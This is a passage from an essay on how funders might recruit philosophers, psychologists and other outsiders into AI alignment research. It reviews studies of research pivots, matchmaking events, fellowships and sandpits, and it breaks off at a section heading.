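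This estimate can't simply be scaled up to get the cost of turning a virologist into an alignment researcher, because it covers small moves by people who were already applying to the NIH. Some of the cost is also specific to laboratories, where a single piece of equipment often costs more than $100,000, while a philosopher can change subject without buying anything. The scientists in the data were also applying for their own grants, and a psychologist who joins somebody else's project for one day a week gives up much less. However, a philosopher starting on alignment has to learn a new literature and get to know new colleagues, and money may not speed that up much.

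I think the importance of distance does carry over. A psychologist who has spent ten years studying how jurors weigh expert witnesses is already close to the question of whether people can judge a debate between AI systems. A call written in the vocabulary of machine learning hides this connection, while one about how laypeople decide which expert to believe makes it obvious, at no extra cost to the funder.

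The NIH doesn't seem to have paid close to four times as much. Winners of its targeted calls received first-year awards about 9% larger than comparable winners in the open competitions, so the calls presumably attracted people already working on related topics. Applicants to the targeted calls were also more established. About 20% of those Myers studied counted as new investigators, compared with 26% in the open competitions. Myers suggests that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists apply for it. An alignment funder that wants unknown young researchers probably needs to do something other than offer larger grants.

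### What happens to the work after a move

Persuading someone to change subject is only useful if the new work is good. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, examined millions of papers and patents to find out how new work fares when researchers move away from what they did before. For papers, they compared the journals that a researcher cites in a new paper with the journals that he or she cited in earlier ones. If $R_{new}$ and $R_{old}$ are lists of how often each journal appears, the size of the pivot is

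$$\phi = 1 - \frac{R_{new} \cdot R_{old}}{\lVert R_{new} \rVert \, \lVert R_{old} \rVert}$$

which is 0 when the mix of journals is the same and 1 when there is no overlap at all. As a simplified example, treat each discipline as if it were one journal, and take a philosopher who has cited 80% philosophy and 20% psychology. A paper on AI deception that cites half philosophy and half machine learning is a pivot of 0.31. If the philosopher instead joins an engineering project and the paper cites 90% machine learning and 10% philosophy, the pivot is 0.89. For the engineer on the same project it might be close to zero.

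The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less other people cited the resulting papers. Papers closest to a researcher's earlier work were among the most-cited 5% about 7% of the time, compared with about 2% for those furthest from it. Researchers may change subject when their old one is going badly, so the move itself might not be the cause. One way Hill and colleagues tested this was to look at unexpected events, including the COVID-19 pandemic, that pushed people out of a subject or pulled them into one. They still found a large penalty, and it held across fields, career stages, and different kinds of collaboration and funding.

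A philosopher who moves into alignment should expect, on average, to write less influential papers for a while, and a funder shouldn't assume that a grant or a good co-author will prevent this. The move may still be worthwhile, because a field with few philosophers may gain more from a moderately cited philosophical paper than philosophy would have gained from a well-cited one. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version of that paper, suggests that the benefits of pivoting need more attention and raises the timing of rewards as another possible explanation for the penalty. If credit for a change of subject comes late, early citations make the penalty look worse than it is. The review also questions the use of journals instead of fields.

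The penalty is a reason to fund newcomers for longer than a year and to let them spend part of their time on their old subject. It is also another reason to start with people whose existing work is relevant to the problem, since their research would have to change less.

### The outsiders who already study AI

AI ethics researchers are among the outsiders closest to AI alignment. They work on fairness, accountability and the harm that AI systems do now, often using ideas from law and the social sciences. Roytburg and Miller set out to measure how rarely AI ethics researchers work with AI safety researchers, whose concerns include loss of control and systems that deceive their users.

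Researchers searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers. They classed an author as pure safety or pure ethics if all the matching terms in that person's papers were of one kind, and as mixed otherwise. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined people from the same camp.

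The 83.1% figure may overstate the divide between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties were with other safety researchers and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties were with other ethics researchers. The three percentages fit together if, for every 100 ties within safety, there are 77 within ethics and 36 between the two (177 out of 213 is 83.1%). Those counts include no ties to a third group. But 51% of the authors with two or more papers had published on both subjects, so the calculation must either leave them out or assign each of them to a side. If it leaves them out, the 83.1% describes only the half of the field that had not published on both, which is bound to look more divided than the whole.

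Other results suggest a real but smaller gap. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected within five co-authorship steps, against 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. They also stress how few people connect the two fields, since the best-connected 1% of authors are on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. That figure was 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration is typical of co-authorship networks.

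The keywords also sort people by topic, not by training. A computer scientist who measures racial bias in a classifier counts as ethics, and a philosopher who writes about deceptive AI counts as safety. Philosophers who publish only in philosophy journals don't appear at all. The study therefore can't show how often engineers work with people from other disciplines, which funders of mixed teams would most like to know.

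Roytburg and Miller counted 2,328 authors who had published at least two papers and used the vocabulary of both AI safety and AI ethics. These authors are possible recruits, and a funder could compile a similar list from conference proceedings in a few days. Not all of them will want to work on alignment. Some ethics researchers think that attention to existential risk takes money and talent away from people whom AI is already harming, and some engineers think that ethicists' recommendations are too vague to implement.

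### Reserving a share of the budget

A funder can also set money aside for outsiders and let them come to the field. The largest precedent is the US Human Genome Project. James Watson, who first led the NIH's part of the project, committed a share of its budget to studying the ethical, legal and social implications of the research (ELSI). The NIH and the Department of Energy each began with about 3% in 1990, when the project started. The NIH share rose to 5%, and in 1993 Congress made that the legal minimum.

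The money created a field in which lawyers, philosophers and social scientists studied topics such as genetic testing, privacy and how insurers may use genetic information. They won hundreds of grants, and from 2004 the NIH's genome institute also funded research centres on these questions. Their work informed the long debate that led to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which restricts how American health insurers and employers can use genetic information.

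Critics have said that the ELSI program built a parallel field. ELSI researchers had their own calls, reviewers and journals, and could have successful careers without ever working on a project with a geneticist. Many studied the consequences of a science whose direction other people had already chosen. Much of this work was at best multidisciplinary rather than interdisciplinary.

The defence of funding ethics research separately is that an ethicist paid from a geneticist's grant is poorly placed to say that the geneticist's project is a bad idea. But critics note that ELSI researchers depended on the genome budget anyway, which may have limited how much they questioned. It also helps to have an established field to recruit from. In 2011, the genome institute began a programme on using DNA sequencing in hospitals and had each project study the ethical and social questions alongside the clinical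 and technical ones. By then there were experienced people to do this work. There was only one Human Genome Project, so nobody can say whether mixed teams would have appeared sooner if the NIH had required them from the start.

In alignment, whether to fund outsiders through a separate budget depends on what the funder wants from them. A separate budget is a sensible way to pay for independent criticism of AI companies. But if the funder wants a psychologist to change how engineers test their models, putting 5% of the money in a separate budget will mostly produce psychology papers about AI. The funder would do better to attach that money to projects that the psychologist and engineers design together.

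### Fellowships

Fellowships bring people into alignment one at a time, by paying each of them to work on it for a few months. Applicants don't need a team or a finished project, so fellowships are useful for people who are too far from the field to know who they would apply with.

The PIBBSS fellowship, whose organisers now call themselves Principles of Intelligence, invites researchers from subjects that study complex or intelligent behaviour, such as biology, neuroscience, economics and philosophy. Fellows spend about three months in the summer working on an alignment question with a mentor from the field. Gates approved of the fellowship for mathematically inclined people in social science, but thought it would be simpler to recruit directly from mathematics.

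The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, took a different approach in 2023. It brought a group of philosophers to San Francisco for seven months to work on conceptual questions about advanced AI, and several of the resulting papers appeared in philosophy journals. Philosophers in a group can check each other's arguments, which a lone philosopher on an engineering team can't expect from colleagues. But they can also go on writing mainly for other philosophers, as many ELSI researchers did for other ethicists. The PIBBSS arrangement looks better suited to producing mixed teams, because a mentor from alignment gives a fellow at least one working relationship in that field, although three months is very little time to learn a subject.

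As with team grants, the number of former fellows who still work on alignment is weak evidence of a fellowship's effect without a comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place. The organiser should also ask both groups whether they work with anyone from another discipline. If a philosopher stays in alignment but works only with other philosophers, the field has gained a researcher, but a funder that wanted mixed teams still needs to connect that philosopher with people from other disciplines.

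## Introducing people who have never worked together

A philosopher who wants to work with an engineer has to find out which engineers care about the same problem, whether any of them has time, and whether the two of them would get on. The time and effort this takes is called a search cost. An online directory reduces only part of this cost, because people don't list their unpublished ideas there. If search costs stop mixed teams from forming, putting suitable people in a room together should produce some joint projects. A group of economists and doctors tested this at Harvard Medical School in 2012.

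### The Harvard experiment

Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017), in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, ran their experiment in a real grant competition. Harvard was offering up to $800,000, mostly as pilot grants of $50,000, for new clinical uses of medical imaging such as MRI. The work needs people who understand the scanners and people who understand the diseases. Anyone who wanted to apply had to describe a medical problem in a short statement and then attend one of three evening sessions, which 402 people did.

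Each evening began with a half-hour talk. Participants then went to one of four rooms, assigned at random, and spent 90 minutes on each other's posters. Each room held 28 to 43 people. On their posters, researchers explained what they wanted to know, why it mattered, and what the research needed in order to succeed. Half the people in a room stood by their posters while the other half walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards everybody received a booklet with the posters and contact details from all three evenings, so the main difference for people in the same room was that they had longer to talk to each other. Applications were due about five weeks later. Each had to name at least two people, at least one of whom had attended.

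More than 26,000 pairs of people attended on the same evening, and 52 of those pairs applied together. The share that applied together was 0.16% for pairs in different rooms and 0.28% for pairs in the same room, which is 75% higher. In a room of 35 people, which holds 595 possible pairs, that difference raises the expected number of joint applications from about 0.95 to about 1.7. Across all twelve rooms, 19 same-room pairs applied together, compared with about 11 expected at the different-room rate. Participants spent a total of about 600 hours in those rooms, or about 75 hours of researchers' time for each extra pair.

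Only six of the 52 pairs who applied had published together before, so the competition brought new people together. But the whole experiment included only about 40 pairs of earlier co-authors, so around 15% of those pairs applied together, more than fifty times the rate for pairs who shared a room.

The 75% figure is very uncertain. Boudreau and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 112%, so the true effect could be almost nothing or could more than double the rate. Even this interval looks too narrow, because their basic estimate is significant only at the 10% level and a 95% interval should therefore include zero. The standard error they report implies a range from roughly −10% to +160%. *The Challenge and the Opportunity of Designing & Executing Field Experiments*, a set of slides by Lakhani, one of the experimenters, warns that the effect rests on a small number of collaborations.

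A World Bank blog post on an earlier version of the paper raised another problem. Someone who sees an exciting poster in their own room may drop a plan to work with somebody else. If so, part of the difference between same-room pairs and other pairs comes from people swapping partners, and the total number of collaborations rises by less than the comparison suggests. Boudreau and colleagues thought competition for partners had mattered little, because joint applications were rare and people could join as many as they liked. They didn't claim that the evenings had improved the research, and reviewers scored proposals from same-room pairs no higher than the others.

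### Who gained from sharing a room

The average matters less to a funder of mixed teams than which pairs produced it. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Boudreau and colleagues published.

| Pairs | Applied together, different rooms | Applied together, same room |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 33 (0.16%) | 19 (0.28%) |
| Same clinical area | 9 (0.4%) | 11 (1.3%) |
| Different clinical areas | 24 (0.14%) | 8 (0.14%) |
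| One imaging specialist, one clinician | 16 (0.16%) | 9 (0.27%) |

Sharing a room had no effect on pairs who worked on different diseases. The whole effect came from pairs in the same clinical area, such as two people who both worked on cancer. Boudreau and colleagues report that the rate for these pairs rose from 0.35% to 0.94%, but 0.94 seems to be the size of the extra effect, not the final rate. They suggest that people with the same background could turn a conversation into a project more easily, and that changing clinical area is hard for a doctor.

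Pairs of one imaging specialist and one clinician, the mix the competition was meant to encourage, gained about as much as the average pair. The evenings probably helped neurologists meet scanner experts who also worked on the brain, though with nine pairs this is a guess. If so, people can differ in their methods as long as they share a problem.

Results for small groups like these can easily change. An early write-up, *Colocation and scientific collaboration* (Boudreau, 2012), also reported larger effects for pairs who had already co-authored and for pairs that included a woman. Neither result was clearly significant in the 2017 paper, but the result for clinical area held in every version of the analysis.

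### Six years later

*Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) followed the Harvard participants' publications from 2013 to 2018. Electronic badges that participants wore at the sessions recorded when two people faced each other within a metre for at least a minute. The badges worked for 306 people, who made up 15,817 pairs.

On average, sharing a room made no difference to how many papers a pair later wrote together. Lane and colleagues then divided the pairs by how much their clinical areas overlapped. A conversation led to about 1.17 extra joint papers over the six years for pairs with a partial overlap, and 0.98 fewer for pairs in the same area. It made no meaningful difference for pairs with no overlap.

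Lane and colleagues explain this as a balance between shared and different knowledge. Two people need enough common knowledge to understand each other, but if they know all the same things, they have little to offer each other and may be competing for the same grants and discoveries. In the months after the sessions, though, people in the same area had been the most likely to apply together. Lane and colleagues think people facing a near deadline prefer partners to whom they have to explain little, and become more willing to work with someone whose knowledge differs from theirs when they have more time.

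The explanation is plausible, but the joint-paper result is fragile. The interval for the estimate of 1.17 papers runs from −0.2 to 2.6. Only 1.9% of pairs (about 300) had a partial overlap, and perhaps 80 of those shared a room. Most pairs published nothing together, but the spread in the data implies that at least one pair wrote more than 30 joint papers. Assigning a few such pairs to different rooms could change the result.

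The method also magnifies small differences. Because people choose whom to talk to, Lane and colleagues used the random assignment to rooms to estimate the effect of a conversation. Sharing a room made a recorded conversation about 13 percentage points more likely, so the estimate is the difference between pairs who shared a room and pairs who didn't, divided by 0.13. A difference of 0.13 papers becomes one paper per conversation. The same method predicts that two people in the same area who talked would cite each other −2.2 times, which is impossible, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

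There is better evidence that some overlap helps people learn from each other. Lane and colleagues counted the subject keywords that each pair's earlier papers had in common, and sorted the pairs into three equal groups. In the middle group, which shared 3 to 11 keywords, a conversation raised the proportion of later keywords passed between the two people from 4.1% to 7.7%. That is about six new keywords each, roughly as many as a typical paper has. Pairs with fewer or more keywords in common showed no meaningful change. This result comes from about 5,000 pairs in the middle group, and it concerns what people went on to study, whether or not they worked together.

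### Choosing the pairs in advance

An organiser can also pick two people and offer them a reason to work together. Deliberately changing who works with whom is called a network intervention. Researchers at the University of Florida tried one because, as *Designing A Network Intervention On The UF Scientific Network* explains, scientists left to choose their own partners tend to stay in their "comfort zone".

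Okraku, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues (2018), in *Using social network analysis to design and evaluate CTSA pilot programs*, mapped which researchers at the university had published together or shared outside grants from 2013 to 2015. (CTSA is an American grant programme for medical research.) They found 15 pairs of similar research communities and picked one of each pair at random. In each chosen community, they looked for the two people who hadn't worked together for three years and whose collaboration would most reduce the average network distance between members. They offered those two a financial incentive to submit a joint proposal.

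Suppose five researchers form a chain in which each has worked only with the next. The average distance between two of them is 2 steps. Linking the two ends cuts the average to 1.5, lower than any other single link would. The method therefore favours introducing the people furthest apart, whether or not they have anything useful to discuss.

Potential collaborators agreed to take part in only 8 of the 15 communities. *Connecting the dots* (Leone Sciabolazza, Vacca and McCarty, 2020) describes the programme's design and how it went, but leaves its effect on productivity to a later evaluation. That evaluation will have trouble detecting an effect, because the trial is very small, with 15 communities in each group, and nearly half of those chosen for a new link never got one. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) simulates adding links to a network of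 computer science co-authors, for instance by supposing that a junior researcher spends a semester in a senior colleague's group. The junior researchers end up better connected, but the simulation assumes that nobody turns down the offer.

The Florida result is still useful to a funder because choosing partners by network analysis failed about half the time, even with money on offer. Introductions through a mutual acquaintance may work better, but they are slow. In *Academic match-makers in sociology* (2026), each match-maker brought a researcher fewer than two new collaborators on average.

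### Evidence since 2021

Nobody appears to have repeated the Harvard experiment with people from unrelated disciplines. The nearest later trial is *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention*, which assigned 95 early-career medical researchers either to a week-long workshop called an Innovation Lab or to a control group. Those offered the workshop reported submitting more grant proposals than the control group. The trial's main measure, a questionnaire on readiness to collaborate, showed little because both groups had scored near the maximum. People who volunteer for a collaboration workshop already tend to like collaborating, so asking them whether they do is a poor way to measure the workshop's effect.

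Other recent evidence is observational. *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* (Zajdela and Landry, 2026) studied the Scialog conferences, which end with teams competing for grants. It found that three people who had talked in the same small group were much more likely to form a team.

### A room of engineers and moral philosophers

An evening for 18 machine-learning researchers and 17 moral philosophers would bring together 306 mixed pairs. If those pairs behaved like the Harvard pairs from different clinical areas, they would produce about 0.4 joint applications, whether or not they had shared a room. Two doctors from different specialties also have far more in common than a philosopher and an engineer do. An organiser who only puts the two groups in a room should expect very few joint applications.

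The Harvard results suggest grouping people by the problem that interests them. The organiser could send applicants ten questions in ordinary language, such as "When people disagree about what an AI system should say, whose answer should it learn?" or "How could we tell that a system had lied and not just made a mistake?" Each applicant would pick two, and people who picked the same question would meet in the same room. An engineer and a philosopher who both chose the question about lying would share a problem but have different methods, like the neurologist and the scanner expert.

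It also makes sense to invite some people who already work in both fields, including those who have published on both AI safety and AI ethics. The partial overlaps at Harvard came from researchers whose statements covered two clinical areas, so the people who gained may have been those who could already talk to specialists in both.

Machine learning researchers and philosophers share some words but use them differently. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the value of a situation is the total reward the system is expected to receive from then on. Moral philosophers use "value" for what is worth wanting or protecting. In machine learning, an "agent" is any program that takes actions, but many philosophers reserve the word for someone who can act for reasons. Two people can talk for 90 minutes without noticing that they mean different things by these words.

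A shared task beforehand would bring this out sooner than a lecture. The organiser could give everyone the same 20 chatbot answers that human raters had disagreed about, and ask them to sort the answers by the reason for the disagreement. The engineers would learn which distinctions the philosophers draw, and the philosophers would see what the training data looks like. Nobody has tested this exercise, but it is a cheap way to build the partial overlap that seemed to help people learn from each other at Harvard. An hour is probably enough to show whether a group can do it.

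At Harvard's poster session, chance decided who stood by their posters first. Here, all the philosophers should stand by their posters first while the engineers walk around, then the two groups should swap, so that nearly every conversation at a poster is between a philosopher and an engineer. What the research needs to succeed should be the largest text on each poster, because it tells a stranger how to help.

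### Whether to attach a grant

We can't tell from the Harvard experiment whether a grant call is necessary, because everyone in it was applying for the same money. There is some evidence that meetings work without one. *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery* (Chai and Freeman, 2019) studied the Gordon Research Conferences, a long-running series of specialist scientific meetings. People who had never worked with anyone else at the conference became more likely to collaborate with other attendees afterwards. But these specialists already shared a subject, and engineers and philosophers may need a stronger reason to keep working together after a meeting.

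A grant call gives people a reason to work together after the event and gives the organiser applications to count, but the deadline can be too short. Five weeks is enough for two cancer researchers to write a proposal, while a philosopher and an engineer may need that long to agree on a question. It would be better to announce a small fund at the event and take applications four to six months later, with a second meeting in between. If the aim is new partnerships, the organiser should also require applicants to have new partners. At Harvard, 148 of the 224 applications included only one person who had been at the sessions, so in most cases the attendee used the event to enter the competition and brought partners from elsewhere.

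### Signs that it is failing

Joint applications are too rare to show whether a single evening worked. An evening that works as well as the Harvard rooms did will still produce none about one time in five, and one with no effect will produce none about two times in five. An organiser needs to count something more frequent. The simplest method is to ask everyone, a month later, which people they have talked to since the event and which of those they hadn't known before. If hardly any of the people named are from the other discipline, the evening hasn't worked, even if people enjoyed it.

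The answers also show what to change. If the philosophers and engineers never spoke at the event, the organiser should change the seating plan or the guest list. If they spoke and then stopped, the organiser should ask why. Some will say they had nothing in common, which suggests choosing people more carefully by the problems they work on. Others will say they had a good idea but no time or money to try it, and another poster session won't help them.

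## Running a sandpit

A sandpit offers a few clear days to work on an idea and some money at the end. This helps people who leave an evening event with a good idea but no time to try it, though a sandpit is an expensive way to introduce people to each other.

The University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC, 2019) assessed a five-day sandpit on the origins of life organised by NASA and the NSF. The event brought together 30 participants, five scientists who acted as mentors and reviewers, four professional facilitators and six programme officers. If all 45 people stayed throughout, this took 225 days of work, roughly one person's working year, before any research began. That much time is reasonable for awarding several million pounds, but a funder with £300,000 would probably do better with a poster evening and a small grant round.

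### Six months ahead

EPSRC starts preparing about six months before a sandpit. It appoints a director from a university or a business, who recruits the mentors and makes sure the call reaches people with the right skills. The facilitators design the activities, write the timetable and change it during the week if the group loses focus. EPSRC also invites people with direct experience of the problem, such as officials, company staff or charity members, to explain it and challenge the researchers.

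The funder normally picks the theme, which is usually broad. Two EPSRC sandpits covered "digital personhood" and the links between water, energy and food supplies. Circle U., an alliance of nine European universities, set no theme for its 2022 and 2023 sandpits. *Fostering interdisciplinary collaboration* (Soriano Redondo, 2024) reports that participants could propose research on anything, and that the results included a project on organic architecture and another on the arts in maternal and family care. Circle U. has since set themes, with democracy in 2025 and, according to its *Join Sandpits 2026*, sustainability in 2026. An open subject suits an alliance that mainly wants its universities to mix, but a funder that wants alignment research would be paying for a week of ideas about other subjects.

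### Choosing the participants

EPSRC looks for four things in an applicant: potential to contribute where disciplines meet, ability to work in a team, ability to explain research to non-experts, and capacity for original ideas. Applicants don't need to know the problem area. In *The Sandpit Experience*, Marian Scott (2015) describes getting into the water, energy and food event after expecting to be turned down. The application was a simple form with questions about teamwork and experience of multidisciplinary research, and none about specialist knowledge. The instructions suggested that psychologists would help choose the participants.

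Selecting for teamwork makes sense because someone who can't listen does far more damage over five days in a small group than in an afternoon committee meeting. But a form about teamwork also favours people who write well about themselves. EPSRC says the mix of participants decides whether a sandpit succeeds, but gives no figures. A funder could cheaply test its selection method by keeping the scores and checking later whether they predicted who joined a team.

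All this assumes plenty of applicants. Circle U.'s 2023 sandpit had 24, according to FOREU2 (2024), a report by a group of European university alliances. The organisers advised seven early-stage PhD students to try again the next year and offered places to the other 17. Two of the 17 dropped out, and four people from outside universities joined the remaining 15. The stated criteria were motivation, interest in interdisciplinary research and openness to creative thinking, but the organisers turned down only the early-stage PhD students, so the criteria can't have affected selection much.

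The organisers noticed that participants who arrive with a finished idea and look for people to join it tend not to engage. An application form can discourage this approach by asking what problem the applicant would like to understand and leaving no space for a project plan.

### The five days

In EPSRC's description of the week, participants first explore the problem with the invited outsiders, sometimes on site visits, and agree on common terms. They then identify what nobody knows yet. Small groups form around the ideas that emerge, and participants decide for themselves which group needs their skills. The groups pitch their proposals, rework them and pitch them again.

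In Scott's account, the first few days went on team exercises, some deliberately far from the topic, and there was a photography competition on Wednesday afternoon. EPSRC's own examples include building structures out of pebbles and spending an evening learning a musical instrument. A plausible justification for the time spent is that a professor is no better at building with pebbles than a junior researcher, so the group gets some practice at working together before rank and expertise matter.

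The teams at Scott's sandpit began writing their pitches on Thursday. They gave several pitches, usually without slides, and heard the strengths and weaknesses of each. They handed in a fairly short final document, and a large panel interviewed them on Friday morning. The organisers announced the successful projects that afternoon.

By Friday the mentors have watched a team take criticism for two days and can tell whether its philosopher is shaping the project or contributing little. But they have also coached the teams, and although they can't win any of the money, they can become attached to a project. A mentor who suggested the central idea on Wednesday isn't a neutral judge of it on Friday. A simple precaution is to add one or two panel members on the last day who haven't coached any team.

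Teams selected on the Friday of a sandpit still have to submit a full proposal before they get a grant. Scott's team had to write and cost its application in a fairly short time before it had its £1.4 million project with seven other organisations. In *EPSRC Digital Personhood sandpit week*, Hall, a mentor at an event with 33 participants and up to £5 million available, also describes teams presenting on Friday and submitting full proposals in the new year. Selection is still valuable because very little competition remains, but participants should hear about the extra work before they come.

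### Which people form teams

The best figures on how strangers at such events form teams come from the Scialog conferences. The Research Corporation for Science Advancement, an American non-profit funder, has run these since 2010. Each lasts three days, with about 50 early-career scientists and ten or so senior facilitators. Participants talk in groups of about ten for 75 minutes, then in groups of three or four. At the end, teams of people who haven't collaborated before write proposals for seed grants. Scialogs are bigger and shorter than EPSRC's sandpits and fund smaller projects, but they follow much the same sequence.

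Sandpits are useful to study because the organisers decide who sits with whom and record it. Research Corporation for Science Advancement's *The Science of Scialog* explains that an algorithm uses a survey taken beforehand to form small groups of people who don't know each other, with a mix of disciplines, research methods and genders. Each group's task is to discuss what working together would look like.

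*Catalyzing collaborations* (Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues, 2021) analysed four of these conferences, with 4,897 pairs of scientists who could have formed a team. At each conference, between 3.5% and 6.3% of pairs did. To compare sessions of different sizes, the study measured interaction as twice the length of the session divided by the number of people in it, assuming everyone speaks equally. Half an hour in a group of four counts as 15 minutes, and 75 minutes in a group of twelve counts as 12.5. By this measure, pairs who ended up on the same proposal had interacted 63% more than pairs who didn't, a difference equivalent to only about 15 extra minutes in a group of four.

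People who were likely to get on anyway might have been put in the same groups, so this difference alone doesn't show that the meetings caused the teams to form. For one conference, Zajdela and colleagues tested this by comparing the timetable the organisers used with 2,500 others that the algorithm had produced and that scored nearly as well. If interaction made no difference, the pairs who later collaborated should have had about as much time together under the unused timetables as under the real one. They had more time together under the real one than under over 99% of the unused ones. The only exceptions were timetables with exactly the same small groups.

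Among pairs who hadn't known each other, about 13% of those who shared a small group went on to write a proposal together, compared with 1.7% of those who could have shared one but didn't (an odds ratio of 8.7). Sharing a room at Harvard had a much smaller effect, though the groups there were far larger and nobody asked them to plan joint work.

However, almost everybody at a Scialog applies for money with somebody, so the small groups may determine who works with whom without increasing the number of teams. This is still valuable to a funder of interdisciplinary teams, because whoever assigns people to the groups has a large influence on which disciplines end up together.

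### A model of team formation

Zajdela and colleagues also built a mathematical model, which treats scientists at a conference like molecules that may or may not react. Let $P$ be the probability that two people will collaborate, $I$ the intensity of their interaction at a given moment, and $I_{max}$ the highest possible intensity, which is a conversation between the two of them alone. In the simplest version,

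$$\frac{dP}{dt} = S\,\frac{I}{I_{max}}\,(1-P) \;-\; W P\left(1-\frac{I}{I_{max}}\right)$$

The first term raises the probability while the two people talk, and the second lowers it while they don't. The constants $S$ and $W$ set how fast interest grows and fades. Intensity is half its maximum in a group of four and a sixth of it in a group of twelve. As an illustration, Zajdela and colleagues assume that interest fades twice as fast as it grows. Two people who stayed in a group of four indefinitely would then settle at a 33% chance of collaborating, compared with 9% in a group of twelve.

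This version wrongly predicts that the pair gradually forget each other completely once the session ends and $I$ drops to zero. The final model therefore gives $P$ two resting levels, a low one for people who hardly noticed each other and a higher one for people who did notice each other, with a barrier in between. A sufficiently intense conversation removes the barrier, and if it lasts long enough, the pair reach the higher level and stay there after they leave the room. A weak interaction leaves the barrier in place however long it lasts, so on this model a whole day of plenary discussion could do less than a good half-hour in a small group.

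The final model did better than seven alternatives at all four conferences, on a criterion that penalises extra complexity, and 84 of 85 data points fell within its 95% intervals. Zajdela and colleagues fitted the constants to each conference separately and tested the model on the same data, so it describes these conferences well but hasn't been shown to predict new ones. At the astrophysics meeting, where people knew each other best beforehand, a model based only on prior acquaintance did nearly as well.

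The model also ends when people sign a proposal. Zajdela and colleagues report in a footnote that neither interaction nor prior acquaintance had a significant effect on whether a proposal won funding. Only 25 of the 109 proposals did, so the study could have missed a moderate effect, but these results don't suggest that more conversation led to better science. It is also unclear whether the teams lasted. The Research Corporation surveys its participants every year, and Andrew Feig, one of its programme directors, says some go on to publish together whether or not they won a grant, but he doesn't say how many.

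### Groups of three

A funder wants more than pairs, because a useful alignment team might need an engineer, a psychologist and somebody who knows the subject the AI system is working on. In March 2026, Zajdela and Landry looked at teams of three from the first conference in each of four Scialog series. There were 52 such teams, out of about 114,000 possible trios.

They distinguished four kinds of contact among three people: all three sat in the same group, each pair met at different times, only two of the pairs met, or only one did. All four were associated with forming a team, but sitting together as three mattered most. Half an hour in a group of three multiplied the odds of the trio forming a team by 22, while half an hour of contact between only one pair multiplied them by 2.4.

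These ratios start from a very low base. With no contact, the fitted model gives a trio about one chance in 20,000, and half an hour together raises it to roughly one in 900. The estimates rest on 52 teams, and Zajdela and Landry say that their results aren't evidence of cause, though the earlier work on alternative timetables makes a causal reading more likely. They suggest that organisers plan trios as well as pairs. A funder that hopes for teams of an engineer, a psychologist and a doctor should seat some such trios together and not rely on the engineer to introduce the other two.

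### Meeting online

The pandemic forced Scialog online, which allowed a comparison between online and in-person conferences. The Research Corporation for Science Advancement reports on a study of nine conferences between 2015 and 2021, five online and four in person, with 573 participants. Assigned discussion groups had a similar effect on who formed teams in both formats. But participants got to know far fewer people at the online meetings, and the researchers judged those meetings about half as effective at building a community. The share of participants who submitted a proposal was 80% online and 88% in person.

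Northwestern Engineering's *Study Reveals Why In-Person Conferences Still Matter in a Virtual World* (2025) reports that the assigned groups accounted for more of the team formation online than in person, where informal contact mattered more. This is probably because people don't meet by chance on Zoom. The organisers tried to recreate an evening drink online, with mixed success because people were tired after a day of calls.

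The online meetings also lasted two days instead of three, gave people an extra week to write, and took place during a pandemic. Any of these differences could explain the 8-point gap in submissions. The comparison is still encouraging for a funder that can't bring everybody to one place, provided the organiser assigns the groups.

### Evaluations of sandpits themselves

There is much less evidence about sandpits proper. The Circle U. evaluation is one of the fuller studies. Soriano Redondo, of King's College London, observed the 2022 and 2023 events, surveyed and interviewed participants, and ran focus groups. Almost all participants reported more interest in interdisciplinary research and a better understanding of it. In 2023, 14 of the 19 participants formed collaborations and prepared four proposals, three of which won funding.

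Most of this evidence is self-reported, collected shortly after an event that participants had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison with people who hadn't gone. King's is also a member of Circle U., so the evaluator worked for one of the organisers. The success rate of three out of four is less impressive than it looks, because the money came from a seed fund that Circle U. had created for these participants and that could support up to three projects. The figure of 14 out of 19 is more informative, because it shows that most of a group of strangers from different countries were willing to write a proposal together within a few months. Soriano Redondo says further research is needed to establish whether the partnerships last. Circle U. has publicised one team from 2022 that was still working together in 2024, with some extra funding.

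Counting proposals can also miss other results. According to FOREU2, some Circle U. participants wrote papers together or designed joint courses.

Norway's research council ran its first sandpit, called an Idélab, in 2014. Maxwell and Benneworth (2018), in *The construction of new scientific norms for solving Grand Challenges*, interviewed scientists from the five projects that it funded, along with the council itself. They concluded that the event seemed to have shifted the researchers' long-term beliefs about how to do research. They spoke only to winners, and the council that ran the event also paid for the study, as Maxwell and Benneworth acknowledge. (It didn't buy their silence. The most detailed criticism of the Idélab comes from the same two researchers.)

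In the United States, where sandpits are called Ideas Labs, most of the published accounts come from people who organise them. The Computing Research Association's *Ideas Lab* (2014) carries an enthusiastic description by Knowinnovation, a firm that facilitates many of these events. It says the first was a lab on synthetic biology, run jointly by the NSF and EPSRC in 2009. UMBC researchers assessed the origins-of-life lab with Knowinnovation, NASA and the NSF, and the university's *Interdisciplinary Science* calls that assessment "exploratory". *Catalyzing collaboration through intentional design* (Bennett and Xiao, 2026) describes a similar but larger American event, a three-day conference on computer models of patients' bodies where over 200 participants formed more than ten teams. Bennett and Xiao write as a designer of the conference and a participant in it.

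The randomised trial of the Innovation Lab is stronger than any of these, but it too relied on participants' own reports.

### Rules that appear on the last day

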